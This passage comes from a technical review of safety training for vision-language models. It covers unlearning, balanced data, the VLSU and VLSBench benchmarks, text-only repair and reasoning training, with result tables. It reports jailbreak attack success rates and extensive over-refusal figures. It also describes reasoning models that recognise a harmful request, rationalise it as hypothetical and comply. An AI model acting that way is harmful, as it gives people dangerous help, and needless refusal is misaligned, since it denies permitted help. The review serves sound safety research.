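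The same mechanism weakens the evidence that RMU avoids over-refusal. Unlearning needs no refusals, but it still needs data divided into harmful and harmless examples, and in VLGuard the opening word predicts that division. A model could learn to scramble its activations whenever a question begins with "share", and so give off-topic answers to harmless "share" questions. Chen and colleagues counted only refusals on these questions, so their 7.56% could leave out the failure that RMU is most likely to cause. The ordinary image tests make a general breakdown unlikely, but they don't include harmless questions that begin with the words that predict harm in VLGuard.

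*Words Before Pixels* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that shares an author with *Safety Mirage*, counts both kinds of failure. Yao and colleagues reworded all of VLGuard's questions into a standard format and applied an NPO-style unlearning method to different mixtures of images and text descriptions. The mixture that best preserved answers to harmless questions still produced refusals or irrelevant answers to 16.8% of them. Another mixture, with twice as many text-only examples, suppressed relevant answers to 97.5% of unsafe questions but did more damage to answers to harmless ones. LLaVA sometimes gives irrelevant answers without any unlearning, so the method does not cause all of these failures. Yao and colleagues still count an irrelevant answer to an unsafe question as a success.

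Unlearning may not be permanent either. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested methods including RMU and NPO on knowledge of celebrities' faces and concluded that many of them hide knowledge without fully removing it.

### Balancing the questions and the answers

A more direct repair is to change the data so that the words no longer predict the label. *SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also paired the questions from a set of harmful image-question pairs with harmless images, using the original model's normal answers as targets. As in ContraSafe-VL, the question alone no longer determined the right response.

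Without these extra pairs, a LLaVA-1.5-7B trained to refuse the harmful pairs also refused all of the harmless ones. Adding them lowered the refusal rate on harmless pairs to 30.3%, while attack success stayed at 0.2%. The model still explicitly refused nearly all of the harmful pairs, whereas the RMU model did not. The study didn't test new question openings.

Chen, Deng and colleagues also tried three unlearning methods that only suppress harmful answers. Without the extra pairs, these methods reduced attack success on the training questions to 2.7% or less, but the models refused none of the harmful questions. The lack of refusals is therefore not unique to RMU.

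Harmless counterexamples can also greatly outnumber the refusals. The training mixture in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* has 1,400 answers to harmless requests and 120 refusals, and it caused only modest over-refusal. The paper describes the harmless examples as a counterweight to refusals that generalize too far.

The wording of the refusals also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the refusals in a text-only safety dataset into a stock sentence, such as an apology, and the reason that followed. They tuned four text models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions when the training refusals began with the stock sentence, 71% when they gave only the reason, and 80% when the reason named the specific request. Compliance with harmful requests rose only slightly. Across the same three versions,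 it was 2%, 2% and 4% on AdvBench, and 2%, 6% and 5% on a second harmful set.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim used the stock sentence only in answers to harmful questions that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. When they tied the sentence to another word, that share stayed at 88% or higher. The effect was less clear for "money". The share of harmless "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in each of the models where they tied the sentence to a different word. Each word had only 50 test questions.

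Even a friendly fixed opening made the model more likely to refuse. When every reason began with a sentence thanking the user for asking, Llama answered 44% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 71% without it. Using 15 different refusal sentences worked better than using one, with 55% answered, but worse than using none. VLGuard's refusals also open with stock apologies, so rewriting them might weaken their link with "share". Nobody has reported trying this on a VLM, and the reasons might become new stock phrases.

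### Training on threatening pictures without refusals

In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used no refusals or harmful requests in training. They had GPT-4o-mini turn abstracts of AI safety papers into descriptions of ominous scenes, and an image generator made 700 pictures from these descriptions. They then trained on 4,200 neutral questions about the pictures, with factual answers. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that a model repeatedly exposed to threatening scenes becomes more cautious in general, just as training on narrow harmful tasks can make a model misbehave more widely.

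The table compares the paper's method, VSFA, with VLGuard tuning. Attack success is an average over FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and SPA-VL, and the refusal rates are for harmless questions from MM-Vet.

| Model | Attack success, untuned (%) | Attack success, VLGuard (%) | Attack success, VSFA (%) | Harmless refused, VLGuard (%) | Harmless refused, VSFA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.71 | 23.97 | 23.76 | 12.65 | 1.82 |
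| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.12 | 15.98 | 15.88 | 10.82 | 3.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.77 | 14.37 | 14.18 | 8.95 | 2.62 |

The averages are nearly equal, but the results differ by attack. On LLaVA, VLGuard was safer on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, while VSFA was safer on SPA-VL, where its attack success rate was 32.45%, compared with 42.64% for VLGuard. The low refusal rates on MM-Vet are encouraging, but MM-Vet tests general ability, not how models handle the harmless but risky-looking requests that most often cause over-refusal.

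Some evidence supports the proposed mechanism. Yang and colleagues found an internal feature, associated with words such as "warning" and "caution", that became more active after training. Strengthening this feature in the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered attack success, and removing it from the trained model raised attack success again. However, something other than the threatening content may activate the feature. The paper reports no comparison with the same questions about ordinary pictures, so practice in giving short factual descriptions could explain part of the gain, because a model that responds to a harmful request by describing the picture would also have a low attack success rate.

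VSFA's training data contain no refusals, so an opening word cannot predict one. But 12 of its 16 question templates begin with "what", so the model may learn to give neutral descriptions mainly in response to that word. Yang and colleagues did not test reworded questions, and Chen, Yao and colleagues ran their rewording tests only on LLaVA-1.5. Running those tests on Qwen3-VL-8B after VLGuard tuning and after VSFA would show whether a current model still learns to rely on the opening word and whether training without refusals prevents this.

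## Harm that appears only when image and text are combined

A model that reacts to alarming words or pictures has nothing to react to when the text and the picture are each harmless. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple, 2026) gives the example of a rooftop photograph with the remark "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Either would be ordinary alone, but together they suggest that the user may be thinking of suicide. The paper introduces a benchmark to measure how often models make such connections.

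### Separate labels for image, text and combination

VLSU contains 8,187 image-text pairs. The image, the text and the combination of the two are each labeled safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content, such as a question about the history of a genocide, touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm, and a model should answer it with care. Three labels with three possible values allow 27 combinations, of which 17 occur in the data. Some of the others are impossible because plainly unsafe text makes the whole request unsafe, whatever the image shows.

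The images are real photographs, so models can't pick up on the artifacts of generated ones. A language model wrote a question for each photograph to fit a particular combination of labels. Trained annotators, usually three, then labeled the text and the image-text pair, and one of the researchers labeled the image. The annotators agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.806).

Palaskar and colleagues mostly tested whether models could label the image-text pairs correctly, not how the models would respond to them. A model may label a request unsafe and still comply with it, so the results measure recognition of harm more than behavior.

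### What 17 models recognized

The simplified test used for all 17 models counted borderline items as safe. F1 combines the share of unsafe items a model finds with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. The last row is calculated from the make-up of the datasets.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench, F1 | VLSU, F1 | VLSU, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 91.0 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
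| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.9 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.8 | 70.9 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 97.8 | 51.9 | 40.8 |
| Labeling everything unsafe | 100 | 49.4 | 32.8 |

Palaskar and colleagues conclude that VLSU is harder than earlier benchmarks. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the earlier benchmarks contain only unsafe items, so false alarms can't lower a model's score. GLM-4.1V scores nearly perfectly on MM-SafetyBench and poorly on VLSU, which is about what one would expect from a model that labels almost everything unsafe. VLSU's main advantage is that it can detect this over-labeling.

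Palaskar and colleagues then broke down the results of five models by combination, using all three labels. The models were about 90% accurate when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe. When the image and text were safe but the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%, compared with 33% for guessing. Unclear labels don't explain the drop, because pairs of annotators agreed on 82.5% of these items, slightly more than on the items where everything was unsafe. But the number of annotator pairs implies that there are only about 40 items with a safe image, safe text and an unsafe combination, so each model's accuracy on them is uncertain by about 15 points either way.

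The models also often labeled safe or borderline combinations unsafe because one part looked unsafe, as with an educational question about a violent historical event.

To check whether the models had misread either part, the researchers also had them label the image and the text separately. In the main analysis, in 34% of the cases where the models mislabeled the combination, they had labeled both parts correctly, so the mistake must have come from combining them. This figure covers errors of every kind, including borderline requests labeled safe, so it isn't the share of dangerous requests that models missed. The pattern also varies between models, and GPT-4o had misjudged both the image and the text in 41% of its errors.

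Telling models to describe the image, restate the text, consider them together and then apply the policy helped only the weaker models. GPT-4o's F1 on the three-label task rose from 45.8 to 54.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 65.3 to 64.3.

Palaskar and colleagues measured refusals in only two models. With an instruction that stressed harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe requests and 62.4% of borderline ones. With an instruction that stressed helpfulness, it refused 53.9% and 10.4%. The instruction made the model more or less cautious overall, but did not fix its trouble telling the two kinds of request apart. (A later section covers tests that use VLSU items to request coordinates.)

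### When the text gives the harm away

Many earlier benchmarks could not detect this failure, because their questions already state the harm that the picture is supposed to contribute. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, call this visual safety information leakage. (The first version of the paper appeared in November 2024.) With $J$ for the verdict of a safety classifier, $m$ for the image and $q$ for the text, an item leaks if

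$$J(m,q)=J(q)=\text{unsafe}$$

In other words, the classifier reaches the same verdict without the picture. Hu and colleagues checked four benchmarks with a version of Llama Guard that takes images:

| Benchmark | Unsafe with image and text (%) | Also unsafe with text alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80 | 54.40 |
| JailbreakV, plain requests | 65.36 | 65.00 |
| HarmBench, multimodal part | 30.91 | 30.00 |
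| VLSafe | 91.35 | 91.08 |

Nearly every item that the classifier flagged was also flagged from its text alone. But the classifier missed more than two-thirds of the HarmBench items, which are all meant to be harmful. If it is poor at detecting harm in images, items whose harm lies in the image would be missing from both counts, and leakage would look more common than it is.

A training experiment avoids this problem. If the text reveals the harm, a model trained to refuse using text alone should do as well as one trained on images and text. Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on the older benchmarks and on their own, VLSBench, which they designed so that the text does not reveal the harm.

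### Testing without the giveaway

VLSBench has 2,241 image-text pairs in six categories of harm. The researchers built it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote a harmful question and an image description about a dangerous object or situation. For existing images, Qwen2-VL-72B wrote the question.
2. GPT-4o reworded the question to remove the harmful content, then discarded versions that were still harmful or had lost their meaning.
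3. An image generator made pictures from the descriptions, and Qwen2-VL-72B checked them and had poor ones redone.
4. GPT-4o removed pairs that didn't match or were safe, and the researchers reviewed the rest.

A typical example pairs a neutral question about "this equipment" with a picture of drugs and syringes. The table shows the percentage of safe responses. The text-only training was ordinary supervised training on refusals.

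| Model and safety training | JailbreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 51.07 | 50.61 | 25.32 | 6.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | 95.75 | 96.40 | 99.64 | 13.99 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard | 81.93 | 99.20 | 95.95 | 21.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO on SPA-VL | 97.14 | 96.60 | 99.91 | 27.01 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 87.49 | 87.20 | 77.48 | 13.77 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | 98.93 | 98.80 | 99.91 | 67.42 |
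| Qwen2-VL-7B, VLGuard | 99.82 | 100.00 | 99.19 | 78.39 |

Text-only training did about as well as training with images on the three older benchmarks, but worse on VLSBench for both models. Hu and colleagues conclude that text-only training is enough when the text reveals the harm, and that training with images is preferable when it doesn't.

The results for Qwen2-VL support a weaker conclusion. Text-only training raised its VLSBench score by 54 points, and training on VLGuard raised it by 65. So most of the improvement did not require safety training with images, even on a benchmark designed to require images. A stronger model may apply what it learned from text to a danger it sees in a picture. It may also have become more cautious about everything, and VLSBench scores can't separate these explanations because the benchmark contains no safe requests. VLGuard's lead is hard to interpret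 for a similar reason, since training on it cut Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, from 53.8 to 30.3, while text-only training cut it to 46.5.

VLSBench scores also depend heavily on what counts as safe. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o count a response as safe only if it refused or included a warning, so even a harmless direct answer counted as unsafe. By that standard, GPT-4o itself scored 21.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 49.8%. Wu and colleagues, whose dataset ContraSafe-VL is discussed below, used a classifier that detects harmful content. Untuned Qwen2-VL-7B scored 80.1% with that classifier and 13.8% in Hu and colleagues' test. Many of the answers that Hu and colleagues counted as unsafe were therefore probably harmless, though they lacked a warning that a careful person might have given.

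A smaller experiment suggests that poor image recognition is only part of the problem. Hu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 200 VLSBench items with written captions and gave the items to text-only language models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded safely to 33.5% of them, compared with 20.5% for the questions alone, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 22.0%, compared with 13.5%. The captions helped, but both models still missed the connection between the scene and the question most of the time. The captions may have left out some of the dangerous details.

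### The case for text-only repair

Text-only training is appealing because text data are plentiful and training on them takes little compute. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for it in *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* They reason that a VLM converts every image into vectors for its language backbone, so a backbone that no longer produces harmful text should be safe whatever the input.

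Their method trains only the backbone, on text, with a loss of three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=-0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}}+\ell_{\text{refuse}}+\ell_{\text{keep}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ is the ordinary training loss on harmful answers, and its minus sign means that training makes those answers less probable. The second term teaches the model to refuse the same requests, and the third keeps its answers to harmless questions close to those of the original model. Unlike the unlearning methods in the previous section, this one trains on refusals.

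Chakraborty and colleagues compared it with training on image-text attacks. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as classified by Llama Guard. The Jailbreak in Pieces attack puts part of the harmful content in the image.

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces (%) | JailbreakV sample (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.69 | 37.50 | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.52 | 1.79 | 2.2 |
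| Unlearning, FigStep images | 28.47 | 21.03 | 14.7 |
| Supervised refusals, FigStep images | 61.11 | 38.22 | 13.7 |
| Supervised refusals, JailbreakV images | 7.86 | 6.79 | 14.3 |

Text-only unlearning worked best against both attacks and took about a sixth of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images stayed at about 68%.

Text had one advantage in this comparison because the text data covered many kinds of harm, while FigStep is a small set in which every picture shows a written request. Supervised training on the more varied JailbreakV images did almost as well as the text method on Jailbreak in Pieces. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether the data include images. This is a good reason to use varied data, but it doesn't show that images add nothing.

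Leakage can explain the JailbreakV result, since Hu and colleagues found that its text reveals the harm. It explains Jailbreak in Pieces less convincingly, because that was not among the four benchmarks they checked. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) also supports some transfer from text to pictures, reporting an attack success rate of only 0.4% on harmful visual inputs after text-based unlearning. But those inputs have the same meaning as the harmful text. A model that has learned to refuse a particular request may recognize it in a picture but still be unable to infer that two harmless parts become harmful when combined.

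The method can also damage the model. When Hu and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model repeated itself on tests of general ability and scored zero on both MME and MM-Vet. Such a model would look safe on almost any benchmark. Hu and colleagues don't explain why Chakraborty and colleagues saw no such damage. One possible cause of the damage is the first term of the loss, which has no lower limit and so carries the risk described in the previous section. Supervised training on text refusals caused no comparable collapse.

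Text-only safety training can fail even when the text states the harm. Zong and colleagues' LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered most harmful instructions paired with a harmless picture after such training. But Hu and colleagues' model, whose safety training also used only text, was safe on nearly all of VLSafe, which likewise pairs harmful text with harmless pictures. The two studies used different safety data, and Zong and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, so either could explain some of the disagreement.

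On balance, training on varied text is a sensible first step for harms that a model could recognize from words. Developers still need to test the trained model with images. The evidence that text alone can teach a model to recognize harm that appears only when a harmless image and harmless text are combined is weak for LLaVA and ambiguous for Qwen2-VL.

### One question with two images

Even when training data includes images, a model may learn to rely on the wording alone. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues paired each of 10,115 questions in ContraSafe-VL (see the section on reward models) with both a safe and an unsafe image.

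To make the pairs, Qwen3-VL-235B wrote questions for existing images and discarded any that were clearly risky without the picture. An image editor then changed each picture to reverse the safety label. Wu and colleagues added a danger to some pictures and removed one from others. If they had only removed dangers, a model could have learned that pictures with signs of editing are safe. They kept a pair only if at least two of three judge models agreed that one version was safe and the other unsafe.

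The rating test from the section on reward models, where a score of 3 or less out of 5 counts as unsafe, confirms that the images matter. The paired questions averaged 3.84 without an image, 4.26 with the safe image and 2.51 with the unsafe one. For Safe RLHF-V, adding the image barely changed the average.

The full dataset has 53,101 requests, including many without a counterpart. Nine VLMs answered each request, and two reward models scored the answers for harmlessness ($h$) and helpfulness ($u$). The preferred answer is the one with the highest combined score:

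$$S=\lambda h+(1-\lambda)u$$

Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$, the weight on harmlessness, to 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the model. Suppose $\lambda=0.8$. If a flat refusal scores 1 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness, its combined score is 0.6. If a careful answer scores 0.8 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, its combined score is 0.84, so it scores higher than the refusal even though it is slightly less harmless.

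Li and Liu describe Safe RLHF-V as also providing separate preferences for helpfulness and safety, but it lacks the matched images. Wu and colleagues trained three VLMs on each dataset with DPO, and for ContraSafe-VL they added the image-comparison loss from mDPO. The table shows the percentage of harmless responses, first averaged over eight safety benchmarks and then for VLSBench alone.

| Model | Average, untuned | Average, Safe RLHF-V | Average, ContraSafe-VL | VLSBench, untuned | VLSBench, Safe RLHF-V | VLSBench, ContraSafe-VL |
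|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.49 | 93.71 | 96.89 | 80.05 | 89.38 | 96.52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80.84 | 96.14 | 96.93 | 81.93 | 92.59 | 96.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.03 | 94.77 | 96.35 | 95.27 | 95.54 | 98.26 |

ContraSafe-VL's lead over Safe RLHF-V was 0.8 to 3.2 points on average and 2.7 to 7.1 points on VLSBench, where the text doesn't reveal the harm. One would expect a larger lead there if the models learned from the matched images to use the picture. But the lead was at most 1.6 points on VLSU's unsafe items, and the two versions of Qwen3-VL tied at 98.8% on SIUO, where the image and text are each harmless alone.

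The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data either, since only ContraSafe-VL used the extra loss. All the models also started preference tuning from a version that Wu and colleagues had already fine-tuned on 20,000 ContraSafe-VL examples. Safe RLHF-V's scores might have been lower without that fine-tuning.

More data improved safety without a steady rise in over-refusal. With 1,000 examples, Qwen2-VL gave harmless responses 87.9% of the time and refused 4.1% of safe requests. The rates were 95.9% and 8.9% with 20,000 examples, and 96.9% and 6.3% with the full dataset. The average score on three tests of general ability fell by about a point for Qwen2-VL and half a point for Qwen3-VL, and rose slightly for InternVL3.5.

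### Recent models

Li and Liu's EviSafe tests, described in the first section, suggest that newer models have not largely solved the problem, despite the scores above 95%. Untuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 92% in Wu and colleagues' tests, answered 34% of EviSafe's unsafe scenarios without the required warning or refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 did so least often of the eleven models, at 20.7%, but the judge classed 29.6% of its results as over-refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 54.0%.

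Li and Liu also had the models in EviSafe report what was relevant to safety. The models averaged 71.4 out of 100 for identifying the evidence in the text and 71.1 for the evidence in the image, but only 43.6 for explaining how the two were related and 51.1 for choosing a suitable response. This agrees with VLSU's finding that models can judge the image and the text correctly and still misjudge the combination. However, a relation is harder to put into words than an object, so a strict comparison with the reference notes may lower the score for explaining the relation.

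Models also sometimes recognized the danger but failed to act on it. In 16.2% of results, the model's report was mostly right but its ordinary answer was wrong. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision chose the right level of caution in 51.1% of its reports but only 31.0% of its ordinary answers. Some models may therefore need training in acting on danger more than in recognizing it.

Refusals learned from text can also fail to carry over to images in recent commercial models. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9% of harmful requests encoded visually and 10.7% of equivalent requests encoded in text.

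Language also affects how well models resist harm in images and in text. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao et al., 2026) tested models on 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages, separating pairs whose harm is mainly in the image from those whose harm is mainly in the text. On average, attacks succeeded more often in languages with plentiful training data when the harm was mainly in the image, but more often in the other languages when it was mainly in the text. Larger and newer Qwen models were safer overall but had a wider gap between languages for harmful text. A fix that uses only English text could therefore leave models vulnerable to harmful images and to harmful text in other languages.

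## Reasoning training and the loss of refusals

A model that reasons in writing before it answers has more chances to notice how a picture changes the meaning of a question. But the training that produces reasoning models can also weaken their refusals, much as visual instruction tuning does. Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this change in *Think in Safety*, using VLMs from 2024 and early 2025 that are all well behind current models.

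### Seven models before and after

Lou and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on five benchmarks. For seven of them, they also tested the model each was trained from. FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and a 280-item sample of JailbreakV measure attack success, where lower is safer. SIUO and MSSBench measure whether a model responds properly to a danger that the user hasn't pointed out, so higher is better. The table gives percentages before and after reasoning training.

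| Reasoning model | Starting model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailbreakV | SIUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 55.8 → 84.8 | 38.5 → 72.3 | 5.7 → 33.6 | 37.1 → 27.0 |
| Mulberry-Llama | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 55.8 → 67.4 | 38.5 → 64.7 | 5.7 → 13.2 | 37.1 → 37.7 |
| LlamaV-o1 | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 55.8 → 59.4 | 38.5 → 53.9 | 5.7 → 13.6 | 37.1 → 33.9 |
| R1-Onevision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.2 → 72.2 | 66.5 → 79.6 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 29.9 → 17.3 |
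| Kimi-VL-Thinking | Kimi-VL | 80.4 → 87.0 | 47.7 → 61.5 | 22.5 → 33.9 | 25.0 → 35.9 |
| LMM-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 66.3 → 69.8 | 66.2 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 18.2 | 24.6 → 21.6 |
| MM-Eureka | InternVL2.5-8B | 71.4 → 72.2 | 59.6 → 60.1 | 15.0 → 11.8 | 28.1 → 28.1 |

Attack success rose by an average of 11.5 points across the seven pairs and the three attack benchmarks. LLaVA-CoT's rates rose by 28 to 34 points, and without it the average rise would be 8.4 points. MM-Eureka hardly changed on two benchmarks and became slightly safer on the third.

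*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss of refusals for R1-Onevision. Its attack success rate on HADES was 69.1%, compared with 19.1% for Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts produced harmful content in the reasoning or the answer, so a model that writes out its reasoning had more text in which harmful content could appear.

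### Does the training method explain the difference?

LLaVA-CoT, Mulberry and LlamaV-o1 learned to reason by imitating written examples, while MM-Eureka and LMM-R1 learned by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. Attack success rose by an average of 18.1 points in the three imitation-trained models and 1.6 points in the two trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that imitation weakens safety more.

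That is an inference, because Lou and colleagues did not train the same model both ways. All three imitation-trained models started from Llama 3.2 Vision, which had the lowest attack success rates and so the most room to get worse. The training method also can't explain why LLaVA-CoT lost so much more than LlamaV-o1, since both started from the same model and learned from examples.

For text models, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, offer a theoretical reason why reinforcement learning might spare refusals. Let $r$ be a path that the model's reasoning can take on input $x$, and $g(r)$ the chance that this path leads to a correct answer. When the reward is for correct answers, the formula from which DPO starts becomes

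$$p^*(r\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose that $\beta=1$, half of all paths succeed, and half are safe. Training then multiplies the odds of a successful path by 2.7. If safety is independent of success, the safe share stays at 50%. If only a fifth of the successful paths are safe and four-fifths of the unsuccessful ones are, the safe share falls to 36%.

The calculation treats each input separately, which limits what it can prove about refusals. The mathematics problems used in training include no harmful requests, but weight changes made for mathematics can also alter the answers to harmful requests, so the experiments matter more. Cho and colleagues report that models trained with reinforcement learning kept or improved their safety on five sets of harmful prompts while they got better at reasoning. Their comparison includes one such model and two imitation-trained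 models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Differences between these three therefore cannot come from the starting model, but they could come from the training data, which differed.

The content of the imitated reasoning may matter too. In text models, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that training on long written reasoning made "self-rationalization", or reasoning that justifies complying with harmful requests, much more common. Across successive versions of the model from that training, attack success was higher when self-rationalization was more common. Training on answers without reasoning showed no such link.

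Harmful examples in the reasoning data probably don't cause the loss of refusals. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies this loss in text models trained on 10,000 reasoning examples. A keyword search flagged only 146 of them, nearly all because the word "ricin" appeared in a science problem.

### Where reasoning helped

Kimi-VL-Thinking is the clearest exception to the general decline. It became easier to attack on all three attack benchmarks, but its score rose by 10.9 points on SIUO, where the danger comes from the combination of image and text. In one example from Lou and colleagues, the starting model answers directly without addressing the risk, while the reasoning model identifies it by examining the details of the scene.

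They conclude that long reasoning helps with this kind of task, but their table supports that for only one model, Kimi. Of the other six, Mulberry-Llama gained 0.6 points on SIUO, MM-Eureka stayed the same, and four got worse, including R1-Onevision, which lost 12.6 points. SIUO has only 167 items, so Kimi's gain comes from about 18 of them.

MSSBench, which presents the same kind of request in safe and unsafe situations, offers some support. In its chat scenarios, Kimi-VL-Thinking responded properly to 23.7% of the unsafe situations, up from 8.7% for Kimi-VL, but its score on the safe ones dropped from 91.7% to 83.3%. Reasoning seems to have made this model better at recognizing danger but also more prone to needless caution.

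A newer comparison is weak evidence in the same direction. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 current models on 195 everyday conversations in which an earlier step makes a later request risky, such as cutting tomatoes on a board that has held raw chicken. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking handled the risk in only 6.2% of conversations, and the Instruct version, which is not a reasoning model, in only 2.9%. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each handled it in more than 92%, though Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge.

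### Replacing the picture with a caption

In LLaVA-1.5, replacing a picture with a caption restored nearly all the refusals. Lou and colleagues repeated this test on four reasoning models and the four models they were trained from, using captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench, image | MM-SafetyBench, caption | JailbreakV, image | JailbreakV, caption |
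|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.49 | 48.21 | 12.50 | 6.79 |
| R1-Onevision | 79.57 | 65.02 | 32.14 | 23.21 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 59.64 | 48.57 | 15.00 | 9.64 |
| MM-Eureka | 60.12 | 50.24 | 11.79 | 10.71 |
| Kimi-VL | 47.74 | 57.56 | 22.50 | 19.29 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 61.49 | 55.71 | 33.93 | 29.64 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 38.45 | 58.52 | 5.71 | 44.29 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 72.26 | 60.06 | 33.57 | 40.36 |

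Captions made six of the eight models safer on MM-SafetyBench. Llama 3.2 Vision became much less safe, and on JailbreakV its attack success rate rose almost eightfold. Its SIUO score also fell, from 37.1% to 22.5%.

Text input is therefore not always safer than image input. A model can learn refusals that depend on a picture being present, as Lee and colleagues' model did when they mixed VLGuard into its visual training. Safety training with images might explain Llama's result in the same way, but Lou and colleagues did not test the cause.

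Reasoning training also changed how the input format affected the models. LLaVA-CoT's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench was 34 points higher than Llama 3.2 Vision's with images, but the gap was less than 2 points with captions. On this benchmark, LLaVA-CoT seems to have lost mainly the refusals that depended on the image.

The caption test now measures perception in newer models. Deng and colleagues replaced the pictures in their conversations with descriptions written by people, and 14 of the 16 models became safer. GPT-6 Sol's rate of unsafe responses did not change, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro's rose by 30.6 points. Removing the pictures without describing them made all 16 models less safe, by as much as 41.4 points, because the conversation alone often left out what made the request risky. The descriptions may have helped partly by drawing attention to the relevant detail, since a writer has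 to choose what to mention.

### Safe reasoning before a harmful answer

Lou and colleagues also judged the reasoning and the final answer separately. These are the results on FigStep, as a percentage of all requests:

| Model | Both safe | Safe reasoning, harmful answer | Harmful reasoning, safe answer | Both harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 13.6 | 29.4 | 14.2 | 42.8 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 8.4 | 30.4 | 4.6 | 48.2 |
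| LLaVA-CoT | 8.8 | 30.2 | 6.4 | 54.6 |
| QVQ-Preview | 24.6 | 46.6 | 4.4 | 24.2 |
| Skywork-R1V | 9.4 | 37.6 | 4.8 | 48.2 |

The percentages in Kimi-VL-Thinking's row add up to only 91.6%. The missing 8.4 points are probably harmful answers, since its attack success rate on FigStep was 87.0%.

Harmful answers often followed safe reasoning, as in about two-thirds of the successful attacks on QVQ-Preview. "Safe" means only that the reasoning contained nothing harmful. Lou and colleagues explain that the models sometimes thought little about a dangerous request and put the harmful material straight into the answer. The table therefore doesn't measure how often a model recognized the harm and then complied.

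Their examples do show that this happens. In some, the reasoning identifies the request as illegal or dangerous, then treats it as hypothetical, educational or humorous and goes on to answer it. Lou and colleagues call this self-deception, and it resembles the self-rationalization found in text models. It is also the written counterpart of harmful requests that a model's activations distinguish from harmless ones but that the model still answers. (VisionReasoner, in a later section, often argues for refusing and then complies.)

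The pattern depends heavily on the benchmark. On MM-SafetyBench, safe reasoning came before a harmful answer in only 1.9% to 6.9% of cases, and the reasoning and the answer were both harmful in 59% to 78%. In FigStep, the model is told to fill in an empty list, and it can plan the list without including anything harmful in its reasoning. This may explain part of the difference.

On MM-SafetyBench, Kimi-VL-Thinking gave a safe answer after harmful reasoning in 25.8% of cases. A developer who shows users the reasoning would still expose them to the harmful content.

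### Training on safety-minded reasoning

Lou and colleagues' repair, also called Think in Safety, teaches a model to consider safety in its reasoning. They built 4,394 examples, 977 of them harmless, from VLGuard and SPA-VL:

1. They selected image-question pairs across 12 kinds of harm, plus safe pairs from VLGuard.
2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B described each image.
3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that takes only text, received the description, the question, the original response and safety rules for that kind of harm. It wrote reasoning that led to the response.
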